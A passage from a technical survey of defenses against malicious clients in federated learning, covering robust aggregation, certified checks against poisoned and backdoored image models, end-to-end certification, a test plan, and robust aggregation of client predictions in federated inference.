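The median and the trimmed mean resist this attack only while most of the clients in a round are honest. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* simulates a system in which that often fails. Of its 500 clients, 175 are malicious, or 35 per cent, and the server draws five at random for each round. The median of five updates withstands two malicious clients, so its guarantee lapses when the server draws three or more. The probability of this is

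$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\frac{\binom{175}{j}\binom{325}{5-j}}{\binom{500}{5}} = 0.181+0.048+0.005 = 0.234$$

About 23 per cent of rounds therefore have a malicious majority, and the chance of ten rounds passing without one is 7 per cent. If three attackers in such a round send identical updates, the median of the five values for every parameter is theirs, so they can replace the whole model with one they prepared.

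Drawing more clients helps a great deal. The next table gives the share of rounds with a malicious majority when the population is large.

| Malicious share of all clients | 5 drawn | 25 drawn | 51 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% | under 0.0001% |
| 35% | 23.5% | 6.0% | 1.4% |

A phone network that draws thousands of devices per round is unlikely to select a malicious majority by chance. Small samples are dangerous even with few attackers, because training takes many rounds. If the chance of a malicious majority is 0.9 per cent per round, a run of 500 rounds would have about four such rounds. The figures also assume that attackers cannot choose when to take part. If they can, they can all join the same round.

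The algorithm in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) has explicit settings for the sample size and the number of malicious clients to tolerate per round. According to *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025), this algorithm needs samples too large for efficient communication and has no protection in rounds with a malicious majority. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) limits the harm in such rounds by clipping, which caps how much a client's gradient may differ from the previous one.

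Otsuka and colleagues instead have the server store the last update from every client, smoothed over time, and apply the robust rule to all of them, including those from clients it did not draw. Updates from malicious clients then remain a minority of those the server merges. Each round that a client misses multiplies its stored update by $1-\alpha p$, where $p$ is the chance of being drawn and $\alpha$ sets how much weight new gradients get. With $\alpha=1$ and $p=0.1$, an update that is ten rounds old has shrunk to 35 per cent of its original size.

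The test used 25 clients, five of them malicious. Each client had a 10 per cent chance of being drawn in a round, so about 7 per cent of rounds would have a malicious majority. On CIFAR-10, ordinary methods collapsed during the first pass over the data, even with a robust aggregation rule. The new method kept training and usually reached the highest accuracy, but it did poorly with some aggregation rules.

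With the constants that Otsuka and colleagues use as an illustration, the guarantee requires a malicious share below $1/(600(1-p))$, or about 0.2 per cent when $p=0.1$. The experiment had a share of 20 per cent, far above that limit. The server must also store an update for every client and see each update individually, which suits a consortium better than a phone network. Nobody seems to have tried the method with adversarial training.

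### Rejecting suspicious rounds

*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* assumes that some rounds will go wrong, so the server checks the merged model after each round using labelled examples that no client trains on. If the new model looks suspicious, the server discards it and keeps the previous one.

The main check is abstract interpretation, which passes a whole set of inputs through the network and bounds every output they could produce. Suppose two input features can each lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and a layer computes $a=2x_1+x_2$ and $b=x_1-x_2$. Then $a$ ranges from 0 to 1.5 and $b$ from −0.5 to 0.5. Plain intervals would allow $a=1.5$ and $b=0.5$ together, which is impossible because $a$ reaches 1.5 only when both features are 0.5, and then $b$ is 0. The check therefore uses zonotopes, shapes that keep track of how the values depend on each other. In this example the zonotope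 has half the area of the box formed by the intervals. The bound still loosens at each later layer, but it never omits a possible output.

The server computes two figures from these bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of held-out inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the bounds rule out any other answer within the limit. The certified loss for an input with correct class $y$ is

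$$\max\Big(0,\ \max_{q\neq y}\ \overline{z_q-z_y}\Big)$$

where the bar marks the upper bound. It measures how far a wrong class might get ahead of the right one, and the server averages it over the held-out inputs. The server accepts a round only if clean, PGD and certified accuracy are all at least 90 per cent of their previous values and the certified loss has changed by no more than 10 per cent.

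The researchers compared an honest model with two that a malicious majority had planted, one distilled and one with a backdoor. The table's "small limit" is 0.1 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. The "full limit", which adversarial training and PGD also used, is 0.25 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, full limit | Certified accuracy, small limit | Certified loss, small limit | Certified loss, full limit |
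|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Honest | 98.8% | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.15 | 33 |
| MNIST | Distilled | 97.2% | 95.2% | 0% | 8,500 | 44,000 |
| MNIST | Backdoored | 98.8% | 94.1% | 0% | 51 | 202 |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | 72.7% | 40.2% | 60.0% | 0.13 | 5,400 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distilled | 78.4% | 44.2% | 0% | 2.1 million | 370 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoored | 74.7% | 32.5% | 41.0% | 1.14 | 15,000 |

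Under PGD, both tampered MNIST models looked more robust than the honest one. The distilled model also lost less than two points of clean accuracy, so the accuracy drop that was a warning sign in the Krum experiment had almost disappeared. On CIFAR-10, the distilled model did better than the honest one on both standard measures, clean accuracy and robustness under PGD.

PGD also failed to find the backdoor's trigger, a set of faint vertical stripes that changed MNIST pixels by at most 0.1. The stripes were within PGD's search range, since it could change each pixel by up to 0.25. Adversarial training largely erased faint triggers like this in central training, but in federated training the attackers wrote the updates themselves and could train the model to keep the trigger.

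The attack shows up as a sudden change from one round to the next, either in certified accuracy at a small limit or in certified loss at any limit. At the full limit, certified accuracy was zero even for the honest models, because the bounds were too loose to certify anything, so a zero there doesn't prove tampering.

### An attack on the certificate

The bounds are sound, so no attack can fool the model on an input the server has certified. But certification is slow, so the server can check only some inputs, 1,000 for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10 in these tests. The researchers designed an attacker who knows which inputs those are. The attacker trains a distilled model, then adjusts it to match the expected certification figures on the checked inputs while keeping the gradients masked everywhere else.

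This worked against a server that checked only certified accuracy at a limit of 0.1. The model passed every test, but changes larger than 0.1 still fooled it. Changes of up to 0.1 failed because forcing the model to be certifiable on more and more inputs also made it more robust on others.

The attack did not work against a server that also checked the certified loss at 0.25. The attacker raised the limit from 0.1 in steps of 0.01, but with 500 checked inputs, half the number the defence used, the search was still stuck after 72 hours. On CIFAR-10 the attack never produced a working model, and attempts to hide a backdoor in this way destroyed the backdoor.

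These results are encouraging, but they come from one attack design and networks of only four and seven layers. A better search might succeed where this one stalled, and larger networks might have enough capacity to satisfy both goals. Larger networks are also harder to certify, since the bounds loosen with depth. The server needs clean, labelled data similar to the clients' data, a requirement many federated systems were set up to avoid.

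The acceptance rule can also miss a gradual decline, because it compares each round only with the one before. Seven accepted drops of 10 per cent in a row would more than halve robust accuracy. The researchers assume that attackers join at random and cannot coordinate over several rounds. A server could catch a gradual decline by comparing each round with the best earlier one. Drawing the checked inputs at random from a larger secret pool would also make the adaptive attack harder.

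The server inspects only the merged model, so the check works with secure aggregation, although the median used alongside it does not. Attackers can still waste rounds. If the server correctly rejected every round with a malicious majority, it would lose nearly a quarter of its training.

### Guarantees that cover both attacks

The certificate above applies to one set of trained parameters and does not account for how poisoning might have changed them. End-to-end certification treats training and prediction as a single function of the training data and the test input, and bounds the output when both may change.

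*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) certifies predictions against both poisoned training data and altered test inputs, with certainty instead of high probability. It replaces every pixel in the training set with an interval of possible values and trains on the intervals. Each model parameter then becomes an interval containing every value that poisoning within the pixel intervals could have produced. The method runs this family of models on an interval version of the test input, and certifies the prediction if every possible output favours the correct class.

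The intervals grow at every training step, so fewer steps give tighter guarantees. If a parameter lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the training step subtracts something between 0 and 0.1, the new value lies between 0.8 and 1.1, and the width grows from 0.2 to 0.3. Subtracting intervals always adds their widths, even when the real values would move together. Wider parameter intervals then produce wider gradient intervals, which widen the parameter intervals further at the next step.

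FullCert reached 75 per cent certified accuracy on Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of two-dimensional points, with changes to each value limited to 0.001. On MNIST images of just the digits 1 and 7, it reached 60 per cent with a limit of 0.0001. Both tests used three-layer networks. A model that always answered "1" would be right about half the time whatever an attacker did, so 60 per cent is a modest gain. The MNIST limit is also about one fortieth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, so the guarantee is a proof of concept that covers no change an attacker could store in such a file.

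Related methods avoid some of these restrictions. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) also bound the parameters, but let the attacker change only a fixed number of examples in each batch. They retrained the last layer of a small network on eye scans. Allowing input changes of up to 0.009, a little over two brightness steps, brought certified accuracy below 50 per cent even without poisoning.

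*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of the looseness comes from the intervals. For a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, interval bounds had a total width of 340 and took two seconds to compute. An exact formulation reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends randomised smoothing to the training set. The method trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the data with noise added, and combines their predictions by vote. If 2 per cent of the examples are poisoned, a sample of 50 contains one on average, and the noise blurs the remaining poison. On images of the digits 1 and 7, over 45 per cent of predictions stayed certified with 2 per cent of the training images poisoned. The attacker could change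 each poisoned image and the test image by a total length of 1, or about nine brightness steps per pixel if spread evenly.

This attacker is far more realistic than FullCert's, but the certified share is lower than a classifier that always gives the same answer would achieve. The method also requires training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

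None of these joint guarantees covers a Byzantine client, which can send any update it chooses. They hold only if the attacker's changes to the data stay within a limit and the prescribed training program then runs on that data. Without a limit on the update itself, the interval for every parameter would be infinite after one round of plain averaging.

Clipping makes the interval finite, and Sosnin and colleagues rely on it in their 2024 paper to cover examples that an attacker can replace entirely. But a finite interval may still be too wide to be useful. Suppose a server averages updates from ten clients, one of them malicious, and clips each parameter's update to between −0.01 and 0.01. The malicious client can then move the average for each parameter anywhere within a range 0.002 wide. Over 1,000 rounds these ranges add up to 2, while most weights in a neural network are much smaller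 than 1. Accounting for how honest clients react to the changed model widens the interval further.

The bounds in *Abstract Gradient Training* also assume a fixed order of the data and a fixed starting point, but a federated server draws clients at random. Computing the intervals requires the training data, which the server does not have. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* mentions an earlier approach that protects against arbitrary clients, but it requires training hundreds of models in parallel and allows only a limited number of malicious clients.

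### A test plan

For now, a defender has to rely mostly on experiments. The defender cannot ask real clients to attack the live system, so has to simulate malicious clients, using public data divided as unevenly as the real clients' data is likely to be. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for research on robust federated learning, provides aggregation rules, nearest-neighbour mixing and a range of attacks on updates, from random corruption to optimised attacks.

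The tester should run the simulation with every combination of adversarial training, robust aggregation and malicious clients switched on or off. That makes eight training runs, or 24 with three random seeds each. Comparing them shows how much damage comes from the attack, from each defence, and from combining the two defences. The experiments in the previous section could not separate these effects. The tester should report results from the final round, because the best round would hide any later collapse.

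At least four attacks belong in the simulation:

- "A little is enough", which damages the model generally.
- The unhardening attack, repeated over many rounds, which removes robustness but preserves clean accuracy.
- The distillation attack, which fakes robustness.
- A backdoor, tested both with repeated small updates and with one enlarged update, since Krum and the trimmed mean fail on different ones.

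Each test should run with the expected number of malicious clients and again with more than the aggregation rule tolerates. If the server samples clients, the tests should include some rounds in which most of the sampled clients are malicious.

The live system needs its own measurements. The table shows which are quick enough to run every round and which can be left until release.

| Measurement on held-out data | When | Reason to investigate |
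|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Every round | A sudden drop, or an unexplained rise |
| Robust accuracy, 10 PGD steps, normal and rescaled scores | Every round | A drop, or a gap between the two figures |
| Classes that the model assigns to altered images | Every round | One class receives most of the errors |
| Certified accuracy and loss at a small limit | Every round, if the network is small enough | A sudden change |
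| Transfer attack | Every 50 rounds and before release | More damage than direct PGD |
| Robust accuracy, 100 steps and 40 restarts | Before release | Well below the 10-step figure |
| Search for backdoor triggers | Before release | A small pattern that sends most images to one class |
| Accuracy for each class and client group | Before release | A group far behind the others |

The third row uses the finding of Niu and colleagues that backdoored models assign most altered images to the attacker's class. This finding matters because the operator of a live system does not know the trigger and so cannot measure backdoor success directly. In the simulation, the figure is exact because the tester plants the trigger.

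The computation for each round is manageable. Running ten PGD steps on 1,000 images twice requires 20,000 gradients, the same number that a client computes when it makes five passes over 500 images with seven-step PGD. The release test, with 100 steps and 40 restarts, requires four million gradients, as many as 200 such clients compute in one round.

The operator needs more test images to detect smaller changes in robustness. When robust accuracy is near 50 per cent, chance can move the figure by up to about three points in either direction with 1,000 images, and by about ten points with 100. Using the same images every round removes much of this noise, but attackers can target those images if they learn which ones they are. The operator can use one fixed set to spot trends and a second, secret set drawn afresh each round.

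## When clients send predictions instead of updates

Federated inference lets organisations pool what their models have learned without merging the models. Each client trains a model on its own data and keeps it. For every query, such as a scan to classify, the server collects a prediction from each client and combines them into one answer. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, give a commercial reason for this arrangement: many companies treat their finished models as proprietary assets, so retraining them together can be impractical or unwelcome.

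When clients send predictions instead of updates, they can attack the system by sending false ones. In *Robust Federated Inference*, Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that applies adversarial training and robust aggregation to the predictions. The defence did better than robust aggregation alone on all three of their datasets, but it does not protect against altered queries.

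### Attacks by clients on a finished model

A prediction here is a list of probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1. On each query, up to $f$ of the $n$ clients may return any such list, where $f < n/2$. This attack partly resembles both attacks covered so far.

| | Poisoned update | Altered input | False prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A client | Anyone who controls an input | A client |
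| Time of attack | During training | After training | After training |
| What changes | The shared model | The input | Up to *f* of the *n* predictions |
| Limit on the attacker | The number of malicious clients | The size of the change | The number of malicious clients; each prediction must be a list of probabilities |
| Duration of the effect | Until later training undoes it | One query | One query |

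The server does not train on the predictions, so small manipulations in the same direction cannot add up over many rounds as they do in training. However, later rounds also cannot correct a wrong diagnosis.

Dhasade and colleagues assume that the set of malicious clients can change from one query to the next, so the server cannot judge a client by its past answers. This assumption is cautious, because a consortium of named hospitals could keep records and exclude a member whose answers were repeatedly far from everyone else's.

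The limit on each prediction makes plain averaging much less fragile than it is in training, where one client can send an update of any size. With 17 clients, a single client can lower the leading class's average and raise the runner-up's by at most 1/17 each, so four malicious clients can close a gap of at most 8/17, or about 0.47. If the leading class would lead by more than that without an attack, plain averaging still gives the same answer.

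### How a small error changes the answer

When the gap is smaller, a robust rule such as the trimmed mean keeps the merged prediction close to the honest average, but this does not guarantee the same answer. Dhasade and colleagues give a counterexample in which three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Their average is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so the answer is the first class. The estimate (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) is only 0.14 away from that average, yet it makes the second class the answer.

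The same example works with any $\varepsilon$ below 1/6 in place of 0.1. The average becomes $(1/2,\ 1/2-\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon)$ and the estimate $(1/2-\varepsilon,\ 1/2,\ \varepsilon)$. The distance between them is $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, so even a tiny error can change the answer. In training, an error that small would barely matter, because the next round would start from almost the same parameters.

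The counterexample does not include an attack, but an attack with this effect is easy to construct. Suppose seven clients classify a photograph as a cat or a dog, and their honest probabilities for "cat" are 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.45, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.57, so the answer is "cat". If the client with 0.6 sends 0 instead, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values gives 0.49, and the answer becomes "dog".

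The median gives "dog" even without an attack, because the middle value is 0.45. Two clients assign a high probability to "cat", but the median does not reflect how high. This probably explains why the median is so much less accurate than the plain average when clients have different expertise. With 17 honest clients and uneven CIFAR-100 data, the median classified 65.0 per cent of images correctly and the plain average 77.9 per cent.

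### The margin condition

Dhasade and colleagues proved when the trimmed mean is safe. Let the margin be the gap between the two highest probabilities in the average of all $n$ honest predictions, including those the malicious clients would have sent. For a query $x$, let $\sigma_x$ be the standard deviation of the clients' honest probabilities for the class on which they disagree most. No attack by $f$ clients can change the answer if

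$$\text{margin} \;>\; \frac{2\,\sigma_x\,\big(\sqrt{\kappa n}+\sqrt{f}\big)}{\sqrt{n-f}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the trimmed mean's robustness coefficient, introduced earlier. The $\kappa$ term covers the rule's error in estimating the average of the remaining honest clients. The other term is needed because that group's average differs from the average of all $n$ clients.

With 17 clients, four of them malicious, $\kappa$ is 3.85. The sum in brackets is 10.1 and the denominator is 3.6, so the margin must exceed about 5.6 times the disagreement $\sigma_x$. A margin of 0.5 is enough only if $\sigma_x$ is below 0.09.

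| Clients | Malicious | Margin needed, as a multiple of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 17 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 8.0 |

The share of queries whose answers an attack can change is at most the share that fail this condition. In experiments, Dhasade and colleagues varied how even the clients' data was and found, as expected, that error under attack fell as the ratio of margin to disagreement rose.

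The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Suppose 16 of 17 clients are certain of "cat" and one is certain of "dog". Then $\sigma_x$ is 0.24 and the required margin is 1.3, so the condition cannot be met, because a margin cannot exceed 1. But if four of the cat clients turn malicious and vote for "dog", the trimmed mean drops four values from each end and still gives "cat" a probability of 0.89. Four attackers can change the answer only if at least five honest clients also vote for "dog".

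The simple argument about plain averaging covers this case because the margin of 0.88 is above 0.47. The theorem gives a better guarantee than that argument only when the clients nearly agree ($\sigma_x$ below about 0.08). An operator can check both conditions on a sample of queries that the clients have answered honestly.

### A trained aggregator

An average gives every client's prediction the same weight, even though one client may be reliable on cats and another on dogs. A small neural network, called an aggregator, can learn to combine the predictions better. *Revisiting Ensembling in One-Shot Federated Learning* (Allouah, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a system called FENS. Twenty clients each trained a model on very uneven CIFAR-10 data and sent the model to the server once. The clients then trained the aggregator together through ordinary federated learning. In the least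 uneven of three tests, the aggregator reached 75.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.4 per cent for a uniform average of the same kind of predictions.

False predictions can also mislead a trained aggregator. To analyse this, Dhasade and colleagues arrange the predictions for a query $x$ in a matrix $H(x)$, with one row per class and one column per client. An attack adds a matrix $V$ that is zero except in at most $f$ columns. The defender looks for an aggregator $\psi$ that solves

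$$\min_{\psi}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \max_{\lVert V\rVert_0\le f}\ \mathbf{1}\big\{\psi\big(H(x)+V\big)\neq y\big\}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\lVert V\rVert_0$ counts the columns that change, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, with the prediction matrix in place of the image. But instead of changing every number slightly, the attacker can replace a few columns completely, as long as each remains a valid list of probabilities. With 17 clients and ten classes, four malicious clients control 40 of the 170 numbers.

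The defender does not know which clients will be malicious, so training has to cover many possible groups. By the count in the paper, there are 61,489 ordered ways to choose up to four of 17 clients. If the aggregator gives the same answer whatever the order of the columns, the number falls to 3,213. A network design called DeepSet has this property:

$$\phi(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\mu\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(z_i)\Big)$$

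One small network, $\rho$, turns each client's prediction $z_i$ into a list of features. The server averages the features, and another small network, $\mu$, turns the average into class probabilities.

Because DeepSet ignores the order of the clients' predictions, it cannot learn that a particular client is reliable on cats. One version of the FENS aggregator could, since it learned a weight for each client and class. But relying heavily on one client is dangerous if that client may be malicious on the next query.

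The server trains DeepSet as follows:

1. It takes a labelled example and the clients' honest predictions for it.
2. It picks up to $f$ clients at random and replaces their predictions with random ones.
3. It adjusts the false predictions in 50 gradient steps to raise the aggregator's loss, converting them to valid probabilities at each step.
4. It repeats this for many random groups of clients and keeps the attack with the highest loss.
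5. It adjusts the aggregator to lower that loss.

For 17 clients, 300 groups were enough, about a tenth of all possible groups. This still takes 15,000 gradient steps per batch, but both networks are small and the clients' own models do not change. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the aggregator's training time from about one minute to 86 minutes. The server trains the aggregator only once, before it answers any queries.

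### Adding robust averaging at inference

The plain average inside DeepSet is still a weak point, because the more a false prediction changes a client's features, the more it can shift the average. Dhasade and colleagues therefore replace that average with a trimmed mean after training and call the result DeepSet-TM. Using the trimmed mean during training too would slow each of the 15,000 steps.

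They also proved a margin condition for this system. It resembles the one for the trimmed mean alone, but the required margin also grows with how strongly the two networks amplify changes in their inputs. The margin depends on how much the honest clients disagree if the system uses the trimmed mean, and on how far the false predictions are from the honest ones if it uses the plain average. If all honest clients send the same prediction, four attackers among 17 cannot affect DeepSet-TM, but they might still change the answer of the version with a plain average.

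### Accuracy under attack

The main tests used 17 clients, four of them malicious, and moderately uneven data. AG-News is a collection of news articles sorted by topic. Dhasade and colleagues ran six attacks. In the simplest, malicious clients reverse their own scores. In four others, they put all their probability on one class. Two of these use the runner-up, one with knowledge of the merged prediction and one without. Another uses the least likely class, and the fourth uses the class least similar to the leading one. In the sixth attack, PGD, the clients search for the most harmful false predictions.

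The table compares DeepSet-TM with the best of four simple rules: the plain average, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the predictions. Each accuracy under attack is the lowest across the attacks named.

| Data | DeepSet-TM, no attack | Best simple rule, all six attacks | DeepSet-TM, all six attacks | Best simple rule, without PGD | DeepSet-TM, without PGD |
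|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5% | 27.8% | 48.2% | 49.3% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | 44.9% | 49.6% | 62.3% | 63.7% |
| AG-News | 86.2% | 55.3% | 77.5% | 74.1% | 77.5% |

Across all six attacks, DeepSet-TM was ahead by 4.7 to 22.2 points. Without PGD, its lead shrank to between 1.4 and 3.4 points. Most of its advantage therefore comes from resisting PGD-like attacks, the kind it was trained on. That still matters because a capable attacker would use something like PGD.

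PGD may not have found the worst attacks on DeepSet-TM. On AG-News, accuracy was 83.2 per cent under PGD, but four of the five simpler attacks pushed it lower, in one case to 77.5 per cent. PGD could have sent the same false predictions as those attacks, so a thorough search would have done at least as much damage. Doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy only to 83.0 per cent. A simple attack that does more damage than a direct gradient attack is a warning sign of gradient masking, as in the Krum experiment. The true worst case could be below 77.5 per cent. A tester could start PGD from the false predictions used in the simpler attacks and keep the most harmful result.

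More uneven data made the attacks more damaging. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case score fell to 43.0 per cent for DeepSet-TM and to 16.4 per cent for the best simple rule. Dhasade and colleagues also varied the number of clients on uneven CIFAR-100 data. DeepSet-TM scored 33.2 per cent with three attackers among ten clients and 50.7 per cent with five among 25. The share of malicious clients fell from 30 to 20 per cent between those tests, which probably explains part of the improvement. The best simple rule improved much less, from 24.0 to 30.4 per cent.

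### How much each part adds

To separate the effects of the two defences, the researchers tested DeepSet with the trimmed mean, with adversarial training, with both and with neither. They left out PGD because the adversarially trained versions had been trained against it. The table gives each version's lowest accuracy under the other five attacks, again with four attackers among 17 clients.

| Version of DeepSet | CIFAR-10, more uneven | CIFAR-100, more uneven | CIFAR-10, less uneven | CIFAR-100, less uneven |
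|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defence | 32.1% | 30.8% | 51.9% | 47.4% |
| Trimmed mean only | 35.5% | 55.0% | 53.7% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial training only | 35.7% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 65.1% |
| Both | 43.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% | 68.0% |

(The paper's summary of these tests lists the last column under moderately uneven data, apparently by mistake. The full system scored 63.7 per cent there.)

On CIFAR-100, either defence alone provides most of the benefit of using both. With the less uneven data, the trimmed mean adds 19.6 points of accuracy and adversarial training adds 17.7, but together they add only 20.6, one point more than the trimmed mean alone. The case for using both is strongest on the more uneven CIFAR-10 data, where each adds about three and a half points alone and the two together add almost eleven.

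When the data was less uneven across clients, the ordinary median, which needs no training, did as well against these five attacks, scoring 69.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 55.1 per cent on CIFAR-10. But under PGD, DeepSet-TM beat the median by 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 14.3 points on CIFAR-10. When all clients were honest, DeepSet-TM was also more accurate on CIFAR-100, at 80.8 per cent against the median's 77.6. A consortium whose members hold fairly similar data could start with the median and train an aggregator only if its own tests show a clear gain.

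### CoPur

*CoPur*, an earlier defence (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), addresses a related problem in which participants hold different information about the same case, such as readings from a phone's motion sensor and a watch's compass. Each participant sends a list of features instead of a prediction, and the server combines the lists to classify the case. A median across participants would be meaningless, because the compass and the motion sensor measure different things.

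CoPur relies on patterns that link the participants' features. Before any attack, the server trains an autoencoder, a network that learns which combinations of features normally occur together. When the server receives features $h$, it looks for the normal combination $l$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert h_i-l_i\rVert$$

where $h_i$ and $l_i$ are the parts belonging to participant $i$. Because the distances are not squared, the sum favours an explanation in which a few participants are badly wrong over one in which everyone is slightly wrong.

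Suppose three sensors always send the same number when they work properly, and the server receives 1, 1 and 9. The total change to the received values is smallest when all three are set to 1, so CoPur recovers the right number. Choosing the nearest normal combination by squared distance would give 3.67 for each, and the error would grow with the false value. But if the third sensor measures something unrelated to the other two, no method can recover its true reading. Liu and colleagues prove that CoPur can withstand attacks from almost half the participants if they all hold the same information, and from fewer as their information overlaps less.

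Adversarial training performed badly in Liu and colleagues' tests. In one test on NUS-WIDE, a collection of web images with text, one of the four participants was malicious. CoPur classified 83.7 per cent of cases correctly, while two versions of adversarial training scored 8.0 and 7.3 per cent, barely above the 4.5 per cent with no defence. Liu and colleagues also doubted that a network could learn to undo false features regardless of their size or which participants sent them.

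Dhasade and colleagues studied an easier problem because their attackers can send only valid probabilities and the order of the clients does not matter. They compared DeepSet-TM with CoPur on CIFAR-10 using an attack in which malicious clients reverse and enlarge their raw scores. CoPur's accuracy fell almost to chance as the attackers enlarged the scores by up to 16 times or as the number of attackers rose from one to four, while DeepSet-TM's remained stable. CoPur held up better on CIFAR-100. With no attack, it was 2.5 points more accurate than DeepSet-TM on CIFAR-10.

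The comparison gives DeepSet-TM an advantage, because CoPur received raw scores of unlimited size while DeepSet-TM received probabilities. CoPur was also designed for participants with different information, and DeepSet-TM would need changes to work in that setting. The better choice depends mainly on what the participants send.

*RIP*, which proposes checking each participant separately for anomalies, points out that false features may survive CoPur if they resemble a normal combination. With only two participants, there may also be too little overlap for CoPur to recover anything. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) considers a company that buys features from a data provider, which may tamper with them to lower the company's accuracy. The company audits as many results as it can without delaying its service, and if it catches the provider cheating, it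 can stop the service and reclaim its costs.

### What the aggregator needs from clients and the server

DeepSet-TM needs clean, labelled data on the server. In their experiments, Dhasade and colleagues reserved 10 per cent of the training data for this, drawn from the same overall distribution as the clients' data. This server data is open to the same objections as the reference data used in robust training. Clients must also answer honestly while the server trains the aggregator. A malicious client could give false answers at that stage so that the aggregator learns to treat them as normal.

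Training the aggregator through federated learning, as in FENS, removes the need for data on the server. But malicious clients can then send poisoned updates during that training, so the operator needs a robust aggregation rule for it as well.

Privacy creates another conflict. Seo and colleagues' stricter definition of federated inference requires that nobody can see the query, the models or any single model's prediction in readable form. DeepSet-TM does not meet this definition because its server sees every prediction. In their own system, FedSEI, each owner splits its model into random-looking shares and distributes them among several computing parties. These parties run the models together and reveal only the merged answer.

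That design also seems to limit attackers, because an owner cannot easily choose a new false answer for each query once it has handed over the shares, though it could still hand over a bad model. The computing parties could in principle calculate a trimmed mean of the hidden predictions. Sorting hidden values takes a lot of computation, but it should take much less here than in training, because a prediction has perhaps 10 or 100 numbers and an update can have millions.

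### Errors that clients share

Every robust rule here assumes that most clients answer a given query soundly. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) tested robust averaging where that assumption is doubtful, in panels of language models that score other models' answers on qualities such as helpfulness. These panels usually average the scores, but one broken judge can distort the average. This can happen without an attacker. In one test, the smallest of the 13 judges produced output that the software could not read on up to 33 per cent of the prompts, and the software recorded those scores as zeros.

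Replacing the average with the geometric median greatly reduced the damage when the researchers corrupted some of the scores. The panel produces a score rather than a class, so a small error stays small. But the geometric median fails when most of a panel fails on the same answer, and the judges tended to fail together, with a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 between their failures.

An altered query can cause this kind of shared failure deliberately. It can change all $n$ columns of the matrix $H(x)$ at once, while DeepSet-TM trains only against changes to $f$ of them. The margin condition doesn't protect against this either, because it guarantees only that the answer with dishonest clients matches the one the same clients would have given honestly to the same query. If an altered scan makes all 17 hospitals confident in the same wrong diagnosis, the condition guarantees that the combined answer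 will be that diagnosis.

Separately trained models make this harder but not impossible, because altered inputs that fool one model often fool others. Xiong and colleagues' attacks on undefended clients almost always succeeded, but that may overstate the danger here. The clients they attacked repeatedly started from a shared model, which isn't necessary in federated inference.

Combining models does not by itself protect against altered inputs. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that systems with several image encoders were only about as robust as their weakest encoder. The encoders all feed into a single language model, so one weak encoder can corrupt the output. A trimmed mean of client predictions would discard one weak client's answer, but it cannot help if the altered query fools most clients.

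An attacker can also combine an altered query with false predictions. Suppose 15 of 17 clients are certain a photograph shows a cat and two are certain it shows a dog. If four of the cat clients send false predictions, "cat" still wins by 11 to 6. If an altered photograph instead fools three of the cat clients, "cat" wins by 12 to 5. Together, the two attacks leave eight votes for "cat" and nine for "dog", so the trimmed mean gives "dog".

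The clients would have to train their own models adversarially to resist altered queries. Each would have only its own data, and in the randomised smoothing tests described earlier, clients with little data built much less robust models when they trained alone than when they trained together. Nobody seems to have tested DeepSet-TM with adversarially trained clients.
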